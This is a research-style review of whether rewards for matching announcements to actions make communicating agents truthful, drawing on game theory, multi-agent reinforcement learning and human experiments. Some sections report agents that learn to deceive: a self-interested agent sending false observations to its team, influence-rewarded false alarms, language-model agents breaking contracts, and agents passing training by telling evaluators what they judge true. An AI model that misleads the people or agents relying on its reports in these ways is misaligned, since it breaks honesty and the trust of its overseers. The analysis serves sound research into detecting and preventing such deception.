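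This looks like a way for a matching reward to produce truthful information after all. It can work, but the reward can also make the sender change its action to fit a misleading announcement. Suppose a safe bridge lets enemies across, so that the base needs a guard, while a rotten one makes them look for a ford, so that the scout does better to patrol. The scout gains $g$ for choosing the right action. It still gets 3 if its partner crosses, and the partner crosses when the scout announces that it will hold the base and stays when the scout announces a patrol. At a rotten bridge, the scout has three choices worth considering:

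| Announcement | Action | Scout's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "I will hold the base" | Patrols | 3 + g |
| "I will patrol" | Patrols | g + β |
| "I will hold the base" | Holds the base | 3 + β |

Honestly announcing a patrol warns the partner. It is the scout's best choice only if the bonus, β, and the scout's own stake in taking the right action, $g$, are both larger than 3, the amount the scout gains by deceiving its partner.

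If $g$ is 1 and β is 2, the scout announces that it will hold the base and then does so, for a payoff of 5. Without the bonus, it would have made the same announcement and gone on patrol. The bonus makes the announcement true, but the partner still crosses a rotten bridge, and nobody watches the ford because the scout stays at the base.

Even when both conditions hold, the scout may add "and the bridge is safe" when it announces a patrol. A partner who understands the scout's habits will ignore those words and infer from the announced patrol that the bridge is dangerous. The message is therefore informative about the bridge even though its claim about the bridge is false.

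### When the state is the only link

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to offer a guarantee. Suppose the scout looks at the bridge, chooses its message from what it sees, and separately chooses its action from what it sees, with nothing else connecting the two. Then someone who already knows the condition of the bridge learns nothing more about the action from the message. The message $M$, the state $S$ and the action $A$ form what mathematicians call a Markov chain, and lecture notes from TTIC point out that such a chain can be read in either direction. The inequality then gives

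$$I(M;A)\le I(M;S)$$

The proof uses the chain rule to expand $I(M;S,A)$ in two ways. The first expansion is $I(M;S)+I(M;A\mid S)$, where the last term is zero by assumption. The second is $I(M;A)+I(M;S\mid A)$, where the last term is at least zero because mutual information is never negative. Therefore $I(M;A)$ can't be larger than $I(M;S)$.

If the assumption were true, a researcher could measure how much information messages carry about actions and conclude that they carry at least as much about the state. The coin-tossing scout violates the assumption. Its messages carry 1 bit of information about its action because both depend on the coin. The bridge can't explain that link, since there are only 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it.

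Without the assumption, the same algebra gives a weaker bound that is always true:

$$I(M;S)\ge I(M;A)-I(M;A\mid S)$$

The subtracted term is how much the messages reveal about the action to someone who already knows the state. For the coin-tossing scout, both terms on the right are 1 bit, so the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. A researcher needs a record of the states to use the bound, and with that record can measure $I(M;S)$ directly.

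A private plan has the same effect as a coin and may seem less contrived. If an agent settles on a plan, announces it and carries it out, the plan links its message to its action in a way that doesn't run through the state. Honesty about intentions consists of exactly this kind of link, so the assumption is least likely to hold for the agents that a matching reward is meant to produce. The assumption also fails if an agent rereads its own message and then acts to fit it.

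The state in the inequality also has to include everything the scout observes, not only the bridge. Suppose a scout patrols on dry days, holds the base on wet ones, and always announces its moves accurately. Its messages then carry a lot of information about the weather, but none about the bridge if the two are unrelated.

### When one symbol has to serve for both

The scout in these examples can vary its report about the bridge freely because its message can contain two claims. If it can send only one of two symbols, changing the report also changes the announcement, and the cancellation fails. The reward then affects reports about the world and may make them worse.

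Suppose the scout now shares its partner's payoffs. It always obeys its orders, which are to hold the base on half of all days and patrol on the rest, independently of the bridge's condition. Its two symbols are "hold" and "patrol". If the pair use the symbols as a code for the bridge's condition, the partner averages 1.6, but the symbol matches the scout's action only half the time, so the bonus averages β/2. If the scout uses the symbols to announce its orders, it earns the full bonus β every time, but the partner crosses without knowing the bridge's condition and averages 0.8. Once β is above 1.6, 0.8 + β exceeds 1.6 + β/2, and the scout stops warning its partner about the bridge. With four symbols, it could report both its orders and the bridge's condition.

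### Rewards that do depend on the state

A reward that depends on the report's accuracy does not cancel out when the scout compares lying with telling the truth. If the scout faced a penalty $k$ for misreporting the bridge, then at a rotten bridge it would get $3-k$ from lying and 0 from telling the truth, so it would tell the truth whenever $k$ was above 3. Fines and audits can impose such a penalty.

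Penalties of this kind don't always produce complete honesty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses a sender that is penalised for misrepresenting its private information, where that information can be any of a whole range of possible states. The sender almost always claims a higher state than it would if the receiver already knew the truth. However severe the penalty, some senders in different states make the same claim at the top of the range, so the receiver can't tell them apart.

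Another approach rewards messages for carrying information about the sender's observations as well as its actions. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) add a training term that favours high mutual information between an agent's message and its whole history of observations, actions and earlier messages. The bridge's condition is part of the scout's history, so the term can reward the scout for reporting it.

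But the term can also reward the scout for reporting something other than the bridge. Eccles and colleagues warn that much of the information in an agent's history doesn't help with the task, and that when the channel is limited, the term isn't enough to make communication useful. Suppose the scout has two symbols and can also see a flag that is red on half of all days. A symbol that tracks the flag carries 1 bit about the scout's history, while one that tracks the bridge carries 0.72, so the term alone favours reporting the flag. Eccles and colleagues intend the term only to get agents to use the channel, and rely on the task reward to make the messages useful. The agents in their experiments share that reward, but the scout and its partner do not.

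Even where developers can check answers during training, doing so may not make an agent honest. Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to report its beliefs honestly. They also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge to be true behaves in training just like one that reports what it believes. Their answers differ later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. Feedback on whether announcements match actions is much weaker evidence than the feedback in this theorem, because it includes no judgement of the report.

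### Shared interests and repeated meetings

A sender that wants its receiver to know the truth will tell it without any matching reward. If the scout had the partner's payoffs, it would lose 4 by calling a rotten bridge safe, so it would have no reason to lie. Partial concern can be enough. If the scout still gets 3 when its partner crosses but also values a share $w$ of its partner's payoff, then at a rotten bridge lying gives it $3-4w+\beta$ and telling the truth gives it $0+\beta$. It tells the truth if $w$ is above three-quarters. The bonus $\beta$ again cancels, so a designer who sees truthful reports after adding a matching reward shouldn't credit the reward for them.

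Repeated meetings can also discourage lies. Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker in their experiments gained nothing by sending unreliable information, because the agents interacted many times and the speaker would lose its influence over the listener. They add that this might not be true of agents that meet only once.

Losing influence penalizes a sender only if it needs that influence, and the scout doesn't when the bridge is safe with probability 0.8. A partner who ignores the scout then goes by the odds and crosses every time, which is what the scout wants. If the probability is 0.6, crossing without the scout's information is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 to the partner, so a partner who ignores the scout stays at home and the scout gets nothing. A trusted, truthful scout would average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round.

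Suppose the partner learns of the lie by falling and never listens again. The scout then gains 3 once and gives up 1.8 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, truth is the better choice when

$$\frac{1.8\,\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 3$$

which means that $\delta$ has to be at least 0.625. The matching bonus appears nowhere in the condition, because a scout that has lost all credibility about bridges can go on announcing its moves correctly and collecting the bonus.

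### A bonus large enough to bind

When the bonus is larger than anything the sender could gain by breaking its word, an announcement is no longer cheap talk, and the sender has in effect moved first. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav model players who announce actions before a deadline and incur a penalty each time they change their announced action. The penalty grows as the deadline approaches. They assume that it eventually exceeds the most a player could gain by switching, whatever the opponent does, and from then on the player is committed.

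One of their examples has a firm deciding whether to enter a market and an incumbent deciding whether to fight. If the firm enters, fighting gives the incumbent 2 and the entrant −10, while not fighting gives them 5 and 3. If the firm stays out, it gets 0, and the incumbent gets 10 by fighting and 12 by not fighting. The incumbent makes a single announcement before both act. An announcement that it will fight isn't credible, since it does better by not fighting whatever the other firm does. A bonus above 3 for matching its announcement makes the threat credible, because 3 is the most the incumbent could gain by backing down. The entrant then stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 plus the bonus, instead of the 5 plus the bonus it would get by announcing that it won't fight. The reward secures honesty about intentions, and the incumbent uses that honesty to keep the other firm out.

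A binding promise can even make a claim about the world credible. Suppose the scout says, "The bridge is safe, and if it breaks under you I will pull you out", and that a rescue would lower its payoff by 5. If the bridge is sound, no rescue is needed. If the bridge is rotten, the scout gets $3-5+\beta$ if it makes the promise and keeps it, 3 if it makes the promise and breaks it, and β if it admits that the bridge is unsafe and keeps its word about its other plans. When β is above 3, the scout does best by admitting the truth, so a partner that crosses only when the scout makes this promise will cross only sound bridges.

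Here the matching reward produces truthful reports, but it now depends on the state as well as on the message and the sender's action. To score any conditional promise, the scoring program has to record whether the condition was met, which in this case means recording whether the bridge broke.

### The exact conditions

For a sender in a given state, with a given announcement and action, a matching reward does not change the choice between a true and a false report if two conditions hold. First, the scoring program uses no information about the state, including whether the condition of a promise came true. Second, the sender could make a false report that earns the same bonus as the true one. These conditions are enough whatever the size of the bonus or the sender's interests. With a bonus based on mutual information, the comparison is between whole patterns of reporting over many rounds.

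The sender then lies if a false report would change what the receiver does in a way the sender prefers, even after counting any loss of trust in later rounds.

The receiver may still learn the state from the announcement if the sender's best action varies with the state. In the bridge game, where a successful lie gains the scout 3, this happens only if the bonus and the scout's stake in taking the right action are both above 3. With a smaller stake, a large enough bonus leads the scout to carry out the misleading announcement.

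## How message-action consistency is measured and trained in reinforcement learning

In the bridge example, we can calculate how much the scout's messages reveal because we know the scout's habits. Researchers who train agents must first choose what to compare the messages with, then use records of play to estimate how much the messages reveal.

Lowe and colleagues compare them with the sender's own next action, which gives speaker consistency, the mutual information between message $m$ and action $a$:

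$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

To estimate $p(a,m)$, a researcher counts the rounds in which the agent sent $m$ and then did $a$, and divides by the total number of rounds. Suppose that in 100 rounds a scout sends symbol 17 and holds the base 40 times, sends 17 and patrols 10 times, sends 18 and holds 10 times, and sends 18 and patrols 40 times. Its move can be predicted from its symbol 80% of the time, and its speaker consistency is about 0.28 bits. Lowe and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so this scout would score 0.19 nats.

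The formula compares a message only with the next action, so a scout that accurately announces what it will do two steps later could score zero.

Positive signalling is the broader term and covers messages that depend on either observations or actions, but later papers have used the name for different halves of that definition. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) quantifies it as the mutual information between messages and actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which pairs terms from game theory with terms from reinforcement learning, defines it as the mutual information between messages and the state. The scout that announces its coin toss and always calls the bridge safe scores 1 bit on the first measure and 0 on the second, so readers need to check which one a high figure for positive signalling refers to.

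A receiving agent shows positive listening if at least one message would change what it does. Lowe and colleagues found agents that signaled even when no other agent was listening, contrary to what one might expect.

### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

In their experiment, two agents with partly overlapping interests play one-round games. Each agent has a payoff table that lists what it earns for every combination of actions, and both agents see both tables. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol. The other reads it and sends a symbol back, and then both act at the same time. The agents have two, four or eight actions, and slightly more symbols than actions.

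When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, each agent settled on a single action, so there was nothing for a message to predict. When Lowe and colleagues drew new random payoffs every round, speaker consistency in the two-action games rose to about 0.19 nats, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols. In a sample pair, one agent clearly signalled its next move. The agents seemed to be learning to announce their intentions.

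As a control, the researchers trained agents with each chosen symbol replaced by a random one before the partner saw it. The messages could not help the agents coordinate, but speaker consistency hardly changed.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner sees random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
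| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Even in normal training, the messages had almost no effect. Lowe and colleagues changed the message an agent received and measured how its action probabilities responded. In 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games, the result was within 2% of the value for a message with no effect. They also trained networks to predict an agent's action, and leaving out that agent's message did not make the predictions significantly worse. The payoff tables, which everyone could see, already gave the same information.

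The correlation comes from how the agents' networks are built. Each agent's network processes the payoffs in shared layers, which feed one output that chooses the action and another that chooses the message symbol. For the agent to choose actions well, training has to arrange the last shared layer so that a linear rule can separate situations that call for different actions. The message output also applies a linear rule to that layer, so it is likely to separate those situations to some degree, even if its weights are random.

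Suppose a unit in the last shared layer has the value +1 when the agent is going to take action 1 and −1 when it is going to take action 2. The message output's initial weights from that unit happen to be 0.9 for symbol 17 and 0 for symbol 18. With the usual softmax, the agent sends symbol 17 about 71% of the time before action 1 and 29% before action 2. If the two actions are equally common, speaker consistency is 0.13 bits, even though the agent has learned nothing about sending messages. Separate networks have no such shared layer, which is why speaker consistency falls to 0.028 in the last row of the table.

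The same pattern appeared when agents played repeatedly and remembered the previous five rounds. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that it could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, a common design in reinforcement learning, though they don't claim it occurs often.

An agent may score well above zero on speaker consistency before a matching reward has had any effect, so the fair comparison for judging the reward is with an agent whose message output is untrained. The experiment doesn't test truthfulness, because both agents saw the whole payoff table and neither had a private fact to report or misreport.

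### A score that falls when messages carry facts

Jaques and colleagues use a normalised version of speaker consistency, meant to show how close a speaker comes to using one symbol for each action and one action for each symbol. It uses entropy, $H$, the number of bits of uncertainty about a variable. For a speaker with $n_A$ actions and $n_M$ symbols, the score is

$$C=\frac12\left[\operatorname*{avg}_{m}\left(1-\frac{H(A\mid M=m)}{\log_2 n_A}\right)+\operatorname*{avg}_{a}\left(1-\frac{H(M\mid A=a)}{\log_2 n_M}\right)\right]$$

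(The published formula has sums in place of these averages, but Jaques and colleagues describe a score between 0 and 1, which requires averaging.)

The term with $H(A\mid M=m)$ is high when each symbol leaves little doubt about the action. The term with $H(M\mid A=a)$ is high when each action leaves little doubt about the symbol, and a scout that reports on the bridge runs into trouble there. Give the scout four symbols, one for each combination of "hold" or "patrol" with "safe" or "unsafe". It tosses a coin for its move, announces the move correctly, and always says the bridge is safe. Someone who knows its move then knows its symbol, so both terms are 1 and the score is 1. (The averages here cover only the symbols the scout uses.)

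Now let the scout report the bridge truthfully. Its symbol still gives away its move, but its move no longer gives away its symbol, because the bridge is unsafe one time in five. The entropy of the symbol for a given move is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72\text{ bits}$$

Four symbols allow at most 2 bits, so the term falls from 1 to $1-0.72/2\approx 0.64$, and the whole score falls to 0.82. The scout kept its word as reliably as before, but it loses almost a fifth of its score because it told its partner about the bridge.

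The score falls when the message varies in ways that the scout's move doesn't explain, as useful information about the world usually does. It doesn't penalise truth itself. A scout that always reports the opposite of the bridge's condition also gets 0.82, and one that picks its report by tossing another coin gets 0.75. If the bridge were safe only half the time, the partner would have more to learn from an honest report, but the truthful scout's score would also drop to 0.75.

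Jaques and colleagues used the score to describe agents after training, which does no harm as long as readers know what it measures. As a training reward, it could teach even a well-meaning scout to stop reporting the bridge's condition. Suppose the scout shares its partner's payoffs, which average 1.6 with truthful reports and 0.8 without them, and also earns $\beta$ times its score. Saying "safe" every time lowers its average payoff by 0.8 and adds about $0.18\beta$ in reward from the score, so the scout earns more by doing this once $\beta$ is above roughly 4.4.

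Other ways of normalising avoid the problem. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* divides the mutual information between actions and messages by its upper limit, which is the smaller of their two entropies. The lying scout's actions and messages each have 1 bit of entropy. The truthful scout's messages have 1.72 bits, but its actions still have 1, so the limit is 1 bit for both scouts and both score 1. This measure therefore neither rewards nor penalises the truthful scout for its report.

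### Training a message to predict the sender's move

Lowe and colleagues measured the link between messages and actions but did not reward it. Zhu and colleagues train for it with a prediction network, whose accuracy puts a floor under the mutual information. If $q(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to action $a$ after reading $m$, then

$$I(M;A)\ge H(A)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid M)\big]$$

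For a scout that holds the base on half of all days, $H(A)$ is 1 bit. If the predictor always gives 90% to the move the scout then makes, the last term is $\log_2 0.9$, or −0.15, so the messages carry at least 0.85 bits about the move. Changing the messages to help the predictor raises this lower bound.

Messages in Zhu and colleagues' system encode observations, so they can predict the sender's action only through what the sender sees. Training them to do so encourages truthful information only when it bears on the sender's own move. It gives a scout whose orders have nothing to do with the bridge no incentive to mention it. That incentive has to come from the receivers, who are working on the same task as the sender. During training, the system adjusts each sender's messages according to how they affect the receivers' choices. On a StarCraft combat benchmark, a simulated football game and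 a task built for the study, the full system outperformed both methods without communication and methods with communication that learn one task at a time.

Those agents are small networks that learn their messages from scratch. Other work tests language-model agents. For example, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures whether they take the actions they publicly announce. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that language-model agents break contracts when it is convenient. They broke fewer when the prompt forbade it or when they had a stake in future dealings, but often at a substantial loss of utility. The paper concludes that it is still unclear how to train language models to make and keep contracts rationally and cooperatively.

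### Tying messages to everything the sender has seen

A speaker may also have no move to announce. Eccles and colleagues built a game in which the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees a different digit and has to name the sum. The speaker does nothing except send the symbol, so a matching reward would have no action to compare with the message, and any useful message has to be about the world.

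Their term for the mutual information between a message $m$ and the speaker's history $x$ still applies, because the history includes the digit:

$$I(m;x)=H(m)-H(m\mid x)$$

This quantity is large when the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall, but picks its symbol predictably once its history is known. Maximising it directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues instead reward high overall entropy and penalise any departure of $H(m\mid x)$ from a target, typically about half the maximum. A speaker with four symbols that optimised only this term would have 2 bits of entropy overall and 1 bit once its history is known. Only half the channel's capacity would then carry information, and the task reward has to provide the incentive to use the rest.

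They also wrote a term that rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives messages than when it receives none. In the digit game, where both players share the reward for a correct sum, none of 50 training runs produced useful communication with neither term. The speaker's term raised this to 98% of runs, and the listener's term to 88%.

In a second game, the speaker could act as well as send messages. One agent could see treasure in a set of tunnels but couldn't reach it, while the other could reach it but would have to search for it. Useful communication emerged in 28% of runs without the extra terms, 84% with the speaker's term and 94% with both. In a typical successful run, one of the five symbols meant the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. To check that the listener was using the symbols, Eccles and colleagues replaced the speaker's messages with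 a constant stream of the symbol for one tunnel. The listener reached that tunnel in about 36 steps on average, instead of 101.

This last test also shows how easily a listener that has learned to trust a code can be misled, since the listener followed the substituted symbol even though it was chosen without regard to where the treasure was. The speaker had no reason to exploit this because both agents earned the same reward. Eccles and colleagues leave open whether their terms would help when interests conflict, and note that signalling and listening can then both harm an agent by making it easier to exploit.

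Adding the mutual information term to a matching reward gives the speaker an incentive to make its messages depend on its observations, but not to make them correct, because the mutual information stays the same if the speaker swaps its symbols. Methods for making reports about the world truthful usually have to compare the report with something, for instance by having a network reconstruct the observation from it.

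### Paying the sender for influence

Jaques and colleagues trained messages on a different quantity, which is how much a message changes what its listeners do. For a sender $k$ and a listener $j$ in situation $s_j$, the influence reward is

$$c=D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j\mid m_k,s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\big]$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One distribution describes how the listener acts after the message it actually received. The other averages over the messages the sender might have sent instead. The sender's reward adds up this quantity over all listeners. Averaged over many rounds, it equals the mutual information between the message and the listener's action, so it leaves out both the sender's own action and the state.

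The agents played two games in which groups of five gather apples and do better if they restrain themselves or share the work. Groups whose messages were trained for influence collected 166 in the first game and 951 in the second, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. In the first game, the best setting rewarded the message output only for influence and not for the task.

Agents trained with the influence reward also sent symbols that tracked their own actions more consistently than those of agents trained without it, though they weren't rewarded for this consistency. Lowe and colleagues found that such consistency can be a by-product of shared network layers, but the comparison agents had the same kind of network, so this doesn't obviously explain the difference. Jaques and colleagues interpret it as senders learning to say something meaningful about their own actions. Their three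 measures of communication all concern the speaker's or the listener's actions, so they don't test whether the symbols were accurate about what the speaker saw.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must be useful to the listener. The listener is free to ignore them and learns only from its own task reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it. In support, they report that agents that were more open to influence also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games. (Agents that are good at learning in general might also be good at learning to listen, which would produce the same correlation.)

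Even if the argument is right, a message can be useful on average and still be false quite often. In the earlier example, where the bridge is safe four times in five, the scout could be rewarded only for influence. If it reports truthfully and its partner follows the reports, the partner crosses 80% of the time and the scout's average reward is 0.72 bits. If the scout also raises a false alarm at three in every eight safe bridges, it says "unsafe" half the time, so the partner crosses half the time. The scout's average reward then rises to 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

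Even if the partner knows about the false alarms, obeying the scout can still be its best choice. When it hears "unsafe", the chance that the bridge is safe is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which is below the two-thirds it needs to break even on crossing. When it hears "safe", the bridge is always safe. Its average payoff is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 0.8 if it ignored the scout and 1.6 if the scout were honest. So the partner is right to keep listening even though 30% of the scout's messages are false, and the scout never faces the loss of influence that was supposed to keep it honest.

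Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward in their own games and found no benefit. In the digit game, none of 50 runs produced useful communication. They argue that this is because, for a fixed listener, the most influential way to send symbols does not depend on what the speaker sees.

This kind of training can also work on language models. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on a game resembling Avalon, in which players with hidden good or evil roles talk, propose teams and vote. The models learned to influence other players' decisions when the reward explicitly included that influence. Because some players need to hide their roles, a changed vote is poor evidence that the speaker told the truth.

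### An agent that learns to misreport

Unlike these experiments, *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) gave a sender a clear reason to lie about what it had seen. In the paper's main task, six agents explore a grid and earn reward for each cell that no agent has visited. Each agent sends its neighbours an encoding of its local observation, which includes nearby obstacles, its position and the cells it has covered.

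They first trained all six agents to maximise the team's total reward. They then replaced one with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward, while the other five stayed fixed. They repeated this in a version where only one side of the map earned reward, and in a task where 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other. The table gives the self-interested agent's average return without the ability to send messages, with it, and after the rest of the team resumed training.

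| Task | Without messages | With messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Exploring one side | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The agent's return more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. In the main task, the cooperative agents' average return fell from 67.1 in the original team to 45.6.

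Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct observations from the cooperative agents' messages, because the agents had invented their own encoding and higher returns alone wouldn't show that messages were false. They could then check the newcomer's messages against the meanings the team had established. By this standard, the cooperative agents' messages were truthful and those of the newcomer, a self-interested agent, were false. The false messages also distorted the other agents' internal estimates of which cells the team had already covered.

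The agent learned to misreport because doing so happened to increase its own reward, which ignored everyone else's, though nobody rewarded lying directly. Its messages described observations and announced no moves, so a reward for carrying out announced moves would not have applied to them.

The self-interested agent's large gains depended on the other agents being unable to learn. Once the others resumed training, they recovered most of their losses, reaching 60.8 in the main task, and the self-interested agent ended up with less than it had earned without messages. Peters and colleagues suggest that partly competitive settings may be vital for robust communication because they give agents a chance to learn to detect lies. Competition also seems to have been necessary for the self-interested agent to benefit from lying. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the map so that it and the team no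 longer competed for the same cells, the agent's messages made no difference to performance.

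## Costless talk in theory and in an experiment with people

The self-interested agent in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment sent false messages because they increased its reward. A sender can also get more reward by telling the truth, even when its reward differs from the listener's and there is no penalty for lying. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether a listener should believe such a sender when it announces what it will do.

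Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together but are leaving work in separate cars. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at any of the town's good restaurants and 0 if they go to different ones. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. This makes her announcement *self-committing*, meaning that the sender wants to carry it out once the receiver believes it. Susan also has no reason to say it if she is going somewhere else, because it would send Roberto to the wrong restaurant. This makes it *self-signaling* too, meaning that the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

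A promise to work hard on a shared project can fail both tests. Suppose Susan and Roberto get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan earns more by slacking whatever Roberto does, so she has no reason to keep her promise even if he believes it. She also wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do, so she would make the promise either way. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by slacking, but both earn less if they both slack than if they both work hard.

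### Aumann's objection

An announcement can pass one test and fail the other. Alice and Bob's earlier game, in which each chose c or d, is better known as a stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two hunters, and hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
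| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the announcement is self-committing. But, like Bob, Artemis would want to be believed even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 otherwise. The announcement therefore isn't self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that it gives Calliope no information.

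If Artemis hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $9p$ to Calliope and hunting rabbits is worth $8p+7(1-p)$, or $7+p$, so stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 7/8. In *Communication in Games*, Dastani considers a version in which a shared stag is worth 100 instead of 9. The probability Calliope needs then falls to 7/99, or about 7%, and Dastani expects both hunters to choose stag whether or not they talk. Aumann's objection to the announcement still applies in that version, but it matters much less.

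Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talking would help the hunters anyway. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether Artemis decides what to hunt before or after she speaks. If she has already decided on rabbits, she will still say "stag". If she hasn't decided yet, she may expect Calliope to believe her, which would give her a reason to hunt stag.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. One of his three versions used the payoffs above, multiplied by ten. When one player wrote an intended action before both chose, both players picked the equivalent of stag in 86% of rounds, compared with 17% when nobody sent a message. Across the three versions, senders who announced "stag" chose it 94% of the time. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the results were closer to those without messages,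 as Farrell's suggestion implies.

Charness also had some students play a prisoner's dilemma, to check whether people were simply honouring what they had written. Senders announced the cooperative action in 79% of rounds but carried it out only about one time in ten.

An experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) gave Aumann's argument more support. Both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a stag hunt like the one above, players who announced "stag" followed through 45% of the time. In a similar game where hunting rabbits paid the same whatever the other player did, so that Aumann's objection didn't apply, they followed through 87% of the time. Both players chose stag in 18.5% of rounds in the first game and 70% in the second.

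In both Clark and colleagues' stag hunt and the matching version from Charness, a player needs to be 7/8 confident before choosing stag that the other player will too, so the size of the risk doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. One difference is that only one player spoke in Charness's experiment, so there was no second announcement to contradict the first or cast doubt on it.

### When the sender's costs are hidden

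In the stag hunt, both players know all the payoffs. In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) interpret the evidence for this case, including Charness's results, as supporting Farrell. They then show that Aumann's objection is much stronger when the sender has private information.

In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and a firm that invests gets back 100 if the other firm invests too and nothing otherwise. The first firm's cost has a one in five chance of being 110 instead, and only that firm knows its cost. If its cost is 110, it will never invest. Without communication, the second firm can expect at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from investing, so it doesn't invest, and neither does the first.

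Suppose that each firm's investment also changes the other firm's profit by an amount $x$, whether or not the other firm invests. If $x$ is −1, a high-cost firm prefers the other firm not to invest, so it has no reason to say falsely that it will invest. The second firm can therefore believe the first when it says "I will invest". If the first firm's cost is low, both invest and earn 9 each.

If $x$ is +1, investing together would be worth 11 to each firm. But a high-cost firm would now gain 1 if its partner invested, so it too would say "I will invest." The second firm can no longer tell the two types apart, so talking cannot get the firms to cooperate and neither invests, even though cooperation has become more valuable.

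Baliga and Morris prove a general version of this result. If the receiver has only two possible actions, and the sender prefers the same one whatever it knows and whatever it plans to do, then no message changes what the receiver does in any equilibrium. The scout and its partner fit this description.

A matching reward solves the problem for the firms. If the first firm gets a bonus above 1 for doing what it announced, a high-cost firm earns more by admitting that it won't invest than by falsely saying it will. The announcement then also reveals the firm's cost, because only a low-cost firm invests. The reward doesn't solve the problem for the scout, because the scout's move doesn't depend on the bridge.

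A claim about a private fact can't be self-committing, because believing that a bridge is safe doesn't make it safer. Such a claim is believable if the sender and receiver have similar enough interests that the sender doesn't gain from deceiving the receiver. Sally's claim was believable for this reason, since she wanted the job that suited her. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when interests overlap only partly, the sender may still be able to convey rough information credibly.

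### A game that allows both kinds of lie

In experiments, people generally lie less than their financial interests would suggest. Most of this research has studied either claims about private facts or announcements of actions, but not both. *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013) compares the two in a single game.

Two players each choose whether to contribute to a shared project or keep their money. The return on a contribution is low, intermediate or high, with equal probability. Only one player, the sender, knows the return; the other player is the receiver. The table shows what a player earns in points.

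| Player's choice | Other player's choice | Low return | Intermediate return | High return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep | Contribute | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| Contribute | Keep | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Contribute | Contribute | 0 | 90 | 180 |

When the return is low, contributing is a waste. When it is high, each player does better by contributing, regardless of what the other does. The intermediate return creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 90 if both contribute and 40 if neither does, but each can gain 10 by keeping the money.

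Contributing means giving up 40 points and getting back 0, 30 or 60, depending on the return. A receiver who knows nothing about the return expects to get back 30 and should keep the points. If the receiver can rule out the low return, the average rises to 45 and contributing becomes worthwhile. So when the return is intermediate, the sender wants the receiver to believe it is high. Pooling means sending the same message in different states so that the receiver can't tell them apart.

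Serra-Garcia and colleagues ran four main treatments, which differed in what the receiver saw before choosing:

- In Sim, the receiver saw nothing.
- In Seq, the receiver saw whether the sender had contributed.
- In Words(s), the receiver saw a message naming one of the three returns.
- In Words(x), the receiver saw a message saying either "I contribute" or "I do not contribute".

The messages were free to send and could be false. *Which Words Bond?* (2010), a working-paper version of the study by Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters, reproduces the instructions, which called the returns "earnings tables" and the two actions A and B. A sender promising to contribute therefore said "I choose B". One hundred points were worth €0.70.

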